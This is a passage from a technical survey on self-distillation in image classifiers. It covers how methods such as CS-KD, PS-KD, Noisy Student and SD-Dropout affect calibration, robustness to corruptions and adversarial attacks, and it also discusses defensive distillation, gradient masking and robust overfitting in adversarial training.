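These results contradict the claim that repeated self-distillation must end in decline, at least for squared error in linear models. But the best alpha depends on how far the model's predictions are from the truth, which cannot be determined from the predictions alone. Dang and colleagues estimate the best alpha from the training labels, while Pareek and colleagues use held-out data. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that the teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine the best alpha. More unlabelled inputs do not necessarily improve the student either.

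## Does self-distillation make a classifier's confidence accurate?

Self-distillation often lowers a classifier's ECE, but the same method with the same settings can correct one network's overconfidence and make another underconfident. Most of the evidence concerns CS-KD, which takes its soft targets from the network's predictions on another image of the same class, and PS-KD, which takes them from the network's predictions one epoch earlier.

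### The original results and a retest

Yun and colleagues measured CS-KD's calibration on five datasets, always with the 18-layer ResNet-18. The table shows ECE in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | CS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.45 | 13.20 | 5.17 |
| TinyImageNet | 14.08 | 2.67 | 7.26 |
| Bird species | 18.39 | 15.70 | 15.44 |
| Dog breeds | 15.05 | 11.60 | 10.46 |
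| Indoor scenes (MIT67) | 17.99 | 8.79 | 15.56 |

CS-KD beat ordinary training every time, but its gain on indoor scenes was small, and label smoothing did much better than CS-KD on two of the datasets. Yun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 images both networks misclassified, the CS-KD network gave less probability to the wrong answer and more to the right one than the ordinary network did.

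On the bird photographs, CS-KD raised accuracy by 12.7 points but lowered ECE by only 3. The same ECE could result from a rise or a fall in the network's average confidence. If the network was overconfident both before and after, its average confidence rose by about 10 points. If it went from overconfident to underconfident, its average confidence fell by about 21 points.

Kim and colleagues, who designed PS-KD, compared several methods on CIFAR-100 using five networks. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over three runs. In the fifth column, the teacher is an already trained copy of the same network.

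| Network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | CS-KD | Finished copy | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.84 | 10.79 | 6.24 | 11.96 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.02 | 3.43 | 12.18 | 6.14 | 6.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 13.80 | 7.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.17 | 22.14 | 5.95 | 6.73 | 9.15 |
| PyramidNet | 8.04 | 3.46 | 14.70 | 10.48 | 1.83 |

In the retest, CS-KD again lowered ECE on ResNet-18, the only network on which Yun and colleagues had measured calibration, but raised it on the other four. PS-KD lowered ECE on four of the five networks but more than doubled it on ResNeXt-29. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had an ECE of 3.84% with ordinary training, 5.79% with CS-KD and 2.51% with PS-KD.

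### Why the results disagree

Kim and colleagues suspect that CS-KD makes large networks overfit, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the two groups also disagree about accuracy on the same network and dataset. With DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues found that CS-KD lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 21.7%, while Kim and colleagues found that it raised it from 20.1% to 20.5%.

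Yun and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001, while Kim and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and used five times as much weight decay for every network except PyramidNet. Kim and colleagues' ordinary networks were more accurate and, on ResNet-18, better calibrated, so CS-KD had less to correct. But CS-KD also did badly on PyramidNet, where they used the same weight decay as Yun and colleagues.

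Tuning matters at least as much. Yun and colleagues chose CS-KD's settings by error rate, not calibration, and Kim and colleagues used one pair of settings for all five networks. When Kim and colleagues tried five random pairs on ImageNet, ECE ranged from 1.46% to 5.45%, always lower than the 5.79% in their main ImageNet comparison. The pair with the lowest ECE gave the class-mate's prediction very little weight, equivalent to an alpha of about 0.09, and was better calibrated than the best PS-KD run in the same search, which had an ECE of 1.85%.

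The ImageNet search used a mini-batch of 512 images instead of 256. ECE with ordinary training was 5.08% in the search and 3.84% in the main comparison, a difference of 1.24 points. PS-KD improved ECE by 1.33 points in the main comparison, which is hardly more than the difference between the two ordinary training runs.

PS-KD also has a tuning problem. Kim and colleagues chose a final alpha of 0.8 on ResNet-18 and used it for all five networks. Their reliability diagrams for ResNet-18 show the number of predictions in each bin, so readers can estimate average confidence by treating each prediction's confidence as the midpoint of its bin.

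| Final alpha | Predictions with confidence above 0.9 | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 68% | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 27% | 0.64 |

Accuracy was between about 74% and 79% in all three cases. The ordinary network was therefore overconfident, the one with an alpha of 0.8 had about the right confidence, and the one with an alpha of 1.0 was clearly underconfident. Kim and colleagues also report underconfidence at alphas above 0.8, even though accuracy was still rising.

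The poor result on ResNeXt-29 is probably also due to underconfidence. That network was fairly well calibrated to begin with. When Kim and colleagues lowered the final alpha to 0.7, which makes the targets less soft, ResNeXt-29's ECE fell from 9.15% to 6.3%. Averaging three PS-KD models, which tends to lower confidence, raised the ECE of ResNeXt-29 to 11.1% but cut that of ResNet-101 from 6.92% to 2.15%. An alpha of 0.8 therefore seems too high for ResNeXt-29 but too low to remove all of ResNet-101's overconfidence.

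On ImageNet, the best alpha in the search was 0.3. ECE was 7.33% at an alpha of 0.5, 13.65% at 0.8 and 17.1% at 0.9. One likely reason is that networks fit ImageNet's training images less closely than CIFAR-100's. Their earlier predictions are then less confident, so the same alpha softens the targets more.

Label smoothing can overshoot in the same way, making a network underconfident. On ResNeXt-29, it gave an ECE of 22.14% and an error rate of 17.6%. Because confidence never exceeds 1, overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, so at least some of the 22.14% must come from underconfidence.

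### A low ECE can hide poor ranking

On ResNet-101, label smoothing had a lower ECE than PS-KD, 3.43% against 6.92%. But its AURC, which is lower when confidence better ranks right answers above wrong ones, was almost twice as high, at 0.096 against 0.049.

The last two columns of the table correct for differences in accuracy using Geifman and colleagues' method, which subtracts approximately r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate. Lower is better in every column.

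| Network | Ordinary | Label smoothing | CS-KD | PS-KD | Ordinary, corrected | PS-KD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.055 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| PyramidNet | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
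| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

PS-KD's most consistent benefit was a better ranking of predictions by confidence, which it achieved on all five CIFAR-100 networks even after correcting for accuracy. The ranking improved even on ResNeXt-29, where ECE got worse. The overall level of confidence was wrong on that network, but rescaling with a single temperature can correct much of this kind of error. On ImageNet, the correction removes the gain, so PS-KD's slightly lower AURC came from higher accuracy.

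Label smoothing, by contrast, worsened ranking on the three networks where it cut ECE substantially, raising AURC by between 73% and 184%. On the other two, ranking improved slightly, but ECE barely fell on one and rose fivefold on the other. CS-KD also worsened ranking on the three networks where its ECE was worst.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) shows how poor ranking affects selective classification, in which a network answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. When at most 1% of the answers could be wrong, the label-smoothed networks in that study could answer for almost none of the ImageNet images. They did slightly better than ordinary networks when they had to answer nearly everything, but fell behind as the threshold rose. In one street scene, an ordinary network and a label-smoothed one both mistook a stretch of sidewalk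 for road, but the ordinary network had low confidence there, while the label-smoothed one had extremely high confidence.

### Comparison with temperature scaling

Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*, retested PS-KD against ordinary training followed by temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ordinary with temperature scaling | ECE, PS-KD | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PS-KD |
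|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 13.04% | 2.68% | 7.82% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| WideResNet-40-1, CIFAR-100 | 11.16% | 2.57% | 3.73% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 7.76% | 2.33% | 6.95% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 6.65% | 1.91% | 2.13% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 3.30% | 0.96% | 3.27% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

PS-KD lowered ECE in all five cases, but temperature scaling lowered it further every time, so these results give little reason to choose PS-KD for calibration alone. PS-KD's advantage is that it also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, which temperature scaling cannot do.

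The retest did not combine the two methods by training with self-distillation and then fitting a temperature. A related experiment in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Feng and Zhang, 2021) suggests that the combination may give disappointing results. It compared ordinary training with three methods that discourage extreme confidence: label smoothing, a penalty on the size of the logits, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The table shows ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling.

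| Dataset | Ordinary | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before scaling, ordinary training had the highest ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it had the lowest on two of the three image datasets and tied with label smoothing for the lowest on the third, CIFAR-100. The setup even favoured the other methods, because Wang, Feng and Zhang chose those methods' strengths by ECE on the test data.

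They attribute the reversal to lost information about which examples are hard. Networks usually learn easy examples first. While the network is still fitting the hard ones, the regulariser holds down its confidence on the easy ones, so the two groups end up with similar confidence. To check this, they recorded, for each training image, the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. In ordinary networks, the highest logits covered a wide range and differed somewhat between images learned early and late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed the logits into a narrow range and largely removed that difference, which rescaling by a single temperature cannot restore.

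Wang, Feng and Zhang did not test self-distillation, and whether their finding applies to it probably depends on the method. PS-KD gives hard images softer targets, and its better ranking on CIFAR-100 suggests that it keeps or even adds information about difficulty. If so, temperature scaling should work well with PS-KD, whose remaining benefit would be better ranking. CS-KD's targets do not reflect how hard each image is, so it seems more likely to share label smoothing's problem.

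Training can improve calibration more than temperature scaling does. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. ECE normally gives no useful gradient, because a small change in confidence leaves each prediction in the same bin, so they let each prediction belong partly to several bins. On CIFAR-100, their methods achieved an ECE 82% lower than ordinary training and 70% lower than ordinary training with temperature scaling, while accuracy fell by a relative 0.7%. These losses target calibration directly, whereas self-distillation affects it only through the teacher's predictions.

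### How much the teacher's own calibration matters

If a student learns its confidence from its teacher, correcting the teacher's confidence first should make the student's more accurate. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested this with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, using one round of self-distillation from an already trained teacher.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.87% | 3.30% |
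| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 89.90% | 0.96% |
| Self-distillation from an uncorrected teacher | 89.88% | 0.99% |
| Self-distillation from a temperature-scaled teacher | 90.23% | 0.51% |

One round of self-distillation with an uncorrected teacher did as well as temperature scaling, and a corrected teacher halved the remaining error. A second experiment covered six generations of self-distillation with a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, starting once from a calibrated teacher and once from an uncalibrated one. The advantage of starting from a calibrated teacher shrank with each generation.

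An uncalibrated teacher can also make the student's calibration worse. When an ordinary WideResNet-40-2 taught the smaller WideResNet-40-1 on CIFAR-100, the student's ECE was 15.18%, against 11.16% without a teacher. With a teacher trained to match its average confidence in each class to how often that class occurs, the student's ECE was 0.98%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute PS-KD's weaker results to the same problem, since its teacher is an unfinished, uncalibrated network.

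Their proof that calibrated teachers produce calibrated students covers only linear models with two classes. Its condition for calibration is also weak, requiring only that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positive labels. A model that gives every example the same probability can meet this condition, so the theorem concerns average confidence, not calibration at each confidence level.

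In a larger study of how the teacher's calibration affects the student's accuracy, *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student on CIFAR-100 with 17 different teachers. They measured calibration error over the probabilities of all classes, using bins with equal numbers of predictions. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy (R²), while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%.

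Their explanation treats an overconfident prediction as a mixture of a calibrated prediction and the one-hot label. If the label makes up a share k of that mixture, the weights in the student's target become:

- **True label:** 1 − alpha + alpha × k
- **Calibrated prediction:** alpha × (1 − k)

With an alpha of 0.9 and a k of 0.5, the calibrated prediction gets a weight of only 0.45. An overconfident teacher therefore has much the same effect as a smaller alpha.

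To test for causation rather than just correlation, Kim, Park and colleagues divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 before ordinary distillation. The student's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.2 points in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100. Its calibration improved too. In one pair, the overconfident part of the student's ECE fell from 11.1% to 2.9%.

However, these experiments do not separate the effect of the teacher's calibration from the effect of its softer predictions. In another pair, the higher temperature made the teacher slightly underconfident and raised its overall calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student's accuracy rose by about a point. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the extreme confidence of the true labels. If so, the best teacher would be one that makes the mixed target accurate, even if another teacher is better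 calibrated.

Two more studies find that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Fan et al. (2024), in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge Through Calibration*, found the same correlation between a teacher's calibration and the success of distillation. They attribute it to the usual loss, which depends on the exact probabilities. With a loss based only on the ranking of the classes, large, poorly calibrated models became better teachers. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) used teachers that account for uncertainty about their own weights. In the best case, a Bayesian teacher's student was 3.18 points more accurate than an ordinary teacher's student, although the Bayesian teacher itself was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Changing the temperature also made less difference with Bayesian teachers, as one would expect if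 their probabilities needed less correction. The teacher and student were different networks in all of these experiments, so the results support calibrating a self-distillation teacher only indirectly.

### Newer methods and newer networks

The PS-KD and CS-KD results on images come from convolutional networks designed before 2020, and better training methods reduce the benefit of self-distillation. Kim and colleagues lowered PyramidNet's ECE from 8.04% to 3.96% without self-distillation by training it with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers. Adding PS-KD lowered it only to 3.46%.

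Work by Adelöw and colleagues (2025) suggests that how a method accumulates old predictions has a large effect on calibration. They calculate that 64% (0.8²) of the random variance between epochs remains in the final targets of PS-KD with a final alpha of 0.8, compared with about 0.5% for their own running average. An older kind of running average gives each new prediction the same fixed weight. Replacing that with a weight that depends on the evidence so far, as their method does, cut ECE from 15.41% to 1.68%, though accuracy also fell somewhat.

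Newer architectures may need a different correction, because several of them are already underconfident on familiar data. Hekler and colleagues found that recent models respond much better than older ones to post-hoc correction, which can raise confidence as well as lower it. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible than temperature scaling and fit a curve from stated to corrected confidence, beat it on every architecture tested.

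## Does it help when inputs change or are attacked?

The calibration results above come from test images that closely resemble the training images. Natural changes, such as fog, and deliberate attacks need separate tests, because only an attacker searches for the network's weak points.

### Noisy Student on corrupted and difficult images

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a teacher and a student to make image classifiers much more accurate on corrupted and difficult photographs. Their method works as follows:

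1. Train a teacher on the labelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Run the teacher on a large set of unlabelled images and keep its predictions as soft targets.
3. Train a student of the same size or larger on both sets, with noise. The noise consists of random distortions of the images, dropout and random skipping of layers.
4. Use the student as the next teacher, and repeat.

The unlabelled set began with about 300 million images. Xie and colleagues kept those that an early classifier labelled with a confidence above 0.3 and balanced the classes, which left 81 million different images. EfficientNet-B7 first taught the much larger EfficientNet-L2. In each of the next two rounds, an L2 taught a new L2, and only these two rounds are self-distillation in the sense used here.

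The table compares the final network with an L2 trained in the ordinary way.

| Test set | Measure | Ordinary training | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find very hard) | Accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, fog and other corruptions) | Accuracy | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-P (gradually changing images) | Rate of changed predictions relative to an older network, AlexNet; lower is better | 23.7 | 12.2 |

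Noisy Student removed a fifth of the errors on ImageNet, a third of those on ImageNet-C and two thirds of those on ImageNet-A. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs usually brings some improvement on changed ones, but the improvement here was much larger than usual.

### How much of the gain comes from self-teaching

Noisy Student differs from ordinary training in several ways. Xie and colleagues tested the role of noise, using EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student. With 130 million unlabelled images (including duplicates), accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% when they trained on those images without noise. With 1.3 million, it rose from 83.3% to 83.9% with noise and fell to 83.2% without it.

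When training adds noise, the student receives a distorted image but must match the teacher's prediction for the clean one. This directly trains the student to ignore the distortion.

The amount of unlabelled data also matters. For EfficientNet-B4, using 1/128 of the unlabelled images raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, using 1/16 raised it by 0.7, and using all of them raised it by 0.8.

A B0 teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a B0 student with 77.9% and a larger B1 student with 79.5%. But B1 reached 79.2% with ordinary training, so most of the larger student's advantage came from its size.

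These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they do not show which part of the method helped on altered ones. Noise probably helped on ImageNet-C, since the training distortions include changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, which overlap slightly with the test corruptions. The unlabelled images could also have helped, because many of them show things outside ImageNet's classes. Noisy Student is therefore good evidence for the whole method, but weak evidence that a network becomes robust by learning from its own predictions.

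### Two random sub-networks that teach each other

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout*, tested a method that needs no extra images. Their method, SD-Dropout, extracts the features of an image once and then makes two copies, randomly setting different features to zero in each. The last layer turns the copies into two predictions, A and B, and the network trains on this loss:

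cross-entropy(label, prediction from all features) + lambda × T² × [KL(A, B) + KL(B, A)]

Each of the two predictions is trained to match the other, so the gradient passes through both, whereas CS-KD holds one of its two predictions fixed. The network can reduce the disagreement between its two predictions by relying on many features, so that losing a few matters less. The extra computation is small because only the last layer runs more than once.

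On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, SD-Dropout raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 74.8% to 77.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.120 to 0.075. It also lowered ECE when combined with other methods, from 0.068 to 0.046 with CS-KD and from 0.117 to 0.056 with the extra classifiers from *Be Your Own Teacher*. On their own, those classifiers hardly improved calibration, as one might expect, since the last classifier never trains on soft targets.

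Part of SD-Dropout's accuracy gain comes from dropout alone. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 53.8% with ordinary training, 64.6% with standard dropout and 66.6% with SD-Dropout. Lee, Park and colleagues made this comparison only for accuracy, so it is unknown how much of the calibration gain standard dropout would provide.

SD-Dropout helped less on corrupted images. Average accuracy across 15 kinds of corruption rose from 47.5% to 48.3%, a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 points on clean images. Accuracy rose on nine kinds, including fog (from 61.1% to 63.3%), but fell on six, including all three kinds of random noise. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 23.1% to 21.9%.

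Lee, Park and colleagues also tested whether the network could detect images unlike its training data. They used a detector called ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each input to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images, ODIN wrongly accepted 79.0% of unfamiliar images when applied to the ordinary network and 70.0% when applied to the one trained with SD-Dropout.

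That apparent gain depends on the threshold. AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, summarises all thresholds. Its average barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.5%. It rose from 82.0% to 84.9% on photographs of scenes but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on house numbers.

### Little evidence on calibration under shift

None of these results shows whether confidence stays accurate when the inputs change. In their robustness tests, Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and how often predictions changed, but not calibration. Lee, Park and colleagues measured accuracy on corrupted images, but ECE only on clean ones.

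Good calibration on clean images cannot fill this gap. The SD-Dropout network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an ECE of 0.075 on clean images. If all of that calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 84.5%. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 48.3%, so its average confidence would have to fall by more than 35 points to match. If it fell by only 15 points, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 21 points, nearly three times as much as on clean images.

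Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their confidence on CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The ordinary network was usually confident about these images, while the one trained to resist attacks was usually uncertain. The attack-resistant network was also more uncertain about the CIFAR-10 images it got wrong.

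This comparison concerns training against attacks, not self-distillation. The resistant network was also less confident on clean, familiar images, so its uncertainty about unfamiliar images does not by itself prove that it could distinguish them from familiar ones.

The next section covers the better-studied case of ensembles under shift, and a later one covers language models that face new kinds of question.

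### Defensive distillation

Accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to resistance to attack. Xie and colleagues attacked L2 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to raise the network's loss. Noisy Student raised accuracy under a strong version of this attack only from 1.1% to 4.4%, although the same training had made the network far better on corrupted images.

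An earlier method used self-distillation specifically against attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*:

1. Train a teacher at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its soft targets for the training images at the same temperature.
3. Train a student of the same design on those targets, also at that temperature.
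4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student is in use.

They expected soft targets to make the network's output change more slowly as the image changes, so an attacker would have to alter the image more. The first tests seemed to confirm this. Their attack tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class, and its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10^30. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step.

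In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the protection failed against a slightly modified version of the original attack. The modified attack made a distilled digit classifier choose the attacker's intended wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels in each. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed about 45 pixels in each. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary network, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it shows no benefit from the defence.

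### How the training hid the gradients

The cause is step 4. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the network is in use, the softmax no longer divides these large logits by 100.

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the distilled network gives it 400, 200 and 100. At a temperature of 1, the distilled network's probability for the second class is about 10^−87. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the probabilities also becomes zero. An attack that uses this gradient then has no direction to follow, even if a tiny change to the image would change the predicted class.

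Carlini and Wagner's main remedy was to divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. In the example, this restores the logits to 4, 2 and 1, and the gradient reappears. The division doesn't change any predicted class, so the attack still targets the same classifier. Defensive distillation had made the network's weak points harder to find using gradients but had not removed them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that the defence can count as "gradient masking", the usual name for this effect.

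The same mechanism makes the network extremely confident. Defensive distillation therefore does the opposite of what researchers want from self-distillation for calibration, although both methods train on soft targets.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that fooled distilled networks on every test image, for both digits and CIFAR-10 and for three ways of measuring the size of a change. Distillation did make the required changes somewhat larger, but Carlini and Wagner considered this of almost no value. In the average case, the Euclidean size of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

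The fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits, and they could not explain why. They advised finding out why an attack fails before trusting a defence, because the reason may be superficial.

### Why adversarial training gets worse with time

The most effective defence in practice is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. It looks for weights that minimise the average of this quantity over the training set:

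largest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause

During training, PGD searches for the harmful change. The experiments below usually limit the change to 8/255, so no pixel value can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of them, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so hiding the model's gradients does not stop it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard and notes that RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences, uses it.

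Adversarial training is prone to what *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) named robust overfitting. When the learning rate drops partway through training, robust accuracy on test images rises briefly and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the decline is worse when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the images.

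One explanation is that one-hot labels are too confident for attacked images. If an attack makes a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog to the network, the label still puts all the probability on "cat". *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a form of label error, which the network eventually memorises.

In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) found two signs of such memorisation. The gradients kept growing late in adversarial training, as they do when a network memorises wrong labels, and the network became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

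### Soft targets inside adversarial training

Soft targets address this problem, and here self-distillation only has to improve a defence that already works. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined soft targets from previously trained copies of the network with an average of the student's weights over time. Both ordinary and robust accuracy improved across five image datasets. They also checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the altered images on another network and so does not need the defended network's gradients.

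Results from their combined method do not show how much self-distillation contributes, but Wu, Wang and Chen later tested the two parts separately. In the later method, ADR, the teacher is a running average of the student's weights. The student trains on attacked versions of an image, and its target is a mix of the label and the teacher's prediction for the clean image. On the CIFAR datasets, the teacher's share of that mix, alpha, rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training.

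ADR also limits the damage from a teacher's mistakes by ensuring that the true class always has the highest probability in the target. When the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, alpha falls by the difference between that probability and the true class's. For example, if alpha is 0.8 and the teacher assigns an image of a cat 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", alpha drops to 0.6, and the target becomes 0.58 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog".

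The table shows ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, first at the best point in training and then at the end. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, with a setting that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

| Dataset | PGD training | PGD training with ADR | TRADES | TRADES with ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% → 43.2% | 50.4% → 47.2% | 50.1% → 48.2% | 51.0% → 50.4% |
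| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% → 19.7% | 26.9% → 24.2% | 24.7% → 23.8% | 26.4% → 25.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.1% → 15.9% | 19.5% → 18.8% | 17.4% → 16.4% | 19.2% → 18.9% |

Self-distillation reduced the late decline in robust accuracy in five of the six comparisons. The exception was TRADES on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy was higher throughout but fell slightly more. Anyone can avoid the decline by keeping the network from its best epoch. On CIFAR-10, PGD training stopped at that point had higher robust accuracy (48.8%) than ADR run to the end (47.2%). Comparing the methods at their best epochs is therefore a better measure of the benefit, and by that measure ADR added between 0.9 and 1.9 points.

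Averaging the weights gives a similar benefit without soft targets. The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 and for WRN-34-10, a larger network.

| Network and dataset | PGD training | With weight averaging | With ADR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 49.9% | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 26.3% | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 18.1% | 19.3% | 19.5% | 20.2% |
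| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 30.2% | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| WRN-34-10, TinyImageNet | 20.8% | 22.8% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

On the larger network, weight averaging alone did better than ADR alone on every dataset, and adding ADR to weight averaging gained only 0.1 to 0.2 points. ADR already computes the averaged weights for its teacher, so a user could deploy the teacher. However, Wu, Wang and Chen reused ResNet-18's settings for the larger network, and better settings might have increased the gain.

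*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* found that self-distillation reduced robust overfitting more when the temperature and the weights on label and teacher were chosen automatically than when the temperature was fixed at 2 and the weights were equal. The automatic version kept the decline in robust accuracy below half a point on every dataset tested. Yu and colleagues use a running average of the network's own predictions instead of a previously trained teacher, and report robust accuracy of up to 56.4%.

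Lee, Park and colleagues found that SD-Dropout raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 37.9% to 47.1%, and likened its effect to that of adversarial training. But even their undefended network's 37.9% was well above the 25.0% that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept under AutoAttack, so the single-step attack was evidently too weak to show real robustness. Given what happened with defensive distillation, SD-Dropout needs to be tested with AutoAttack before anyone relies on the gain.

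### A teacher that knows when to be unsure

A self-teacher can also make robust overfitting worse. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) took teachers from two points in the same adversarial training run. The teacher from the best epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, while the one from the last epoch increased it.

They trace the difference to training images that a network of a given design cannot learn to classify robustly. For each design, they trained 60 networks by six methods and looked for CIFAR-10 images that all 60 got wrong under attack at their best epoch. Of the 50,000 training images, 5,217 met this test for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. Training on the labels pushes the network to be confident about these images, but it can do that only by memorising accidental details.

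The teacher's confidence matters because it changes the gradient. Suppose there are two classes and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 on such an image. If the teacher gives the true class 0.99, a gradient of size 0.49 pushes the student towards that class, and the push continues until the student has memorised something about the image. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero. Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot detect one of two useful features. If the teacher is unsure wherever only the undetectable feature is present, the student's robust test error approaches zero. If the teacher is confident there, the error stays near or above one half, even though the student has learned the other feature.

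This probably explains why the two self-teachers produce different results. At its best epoch, the network has not yet memorised the images it cannot learn robustly, so its soft targets for them remain uncertain. By the last epoch it has memorised many of them, and the student learns its unjustified confidence.

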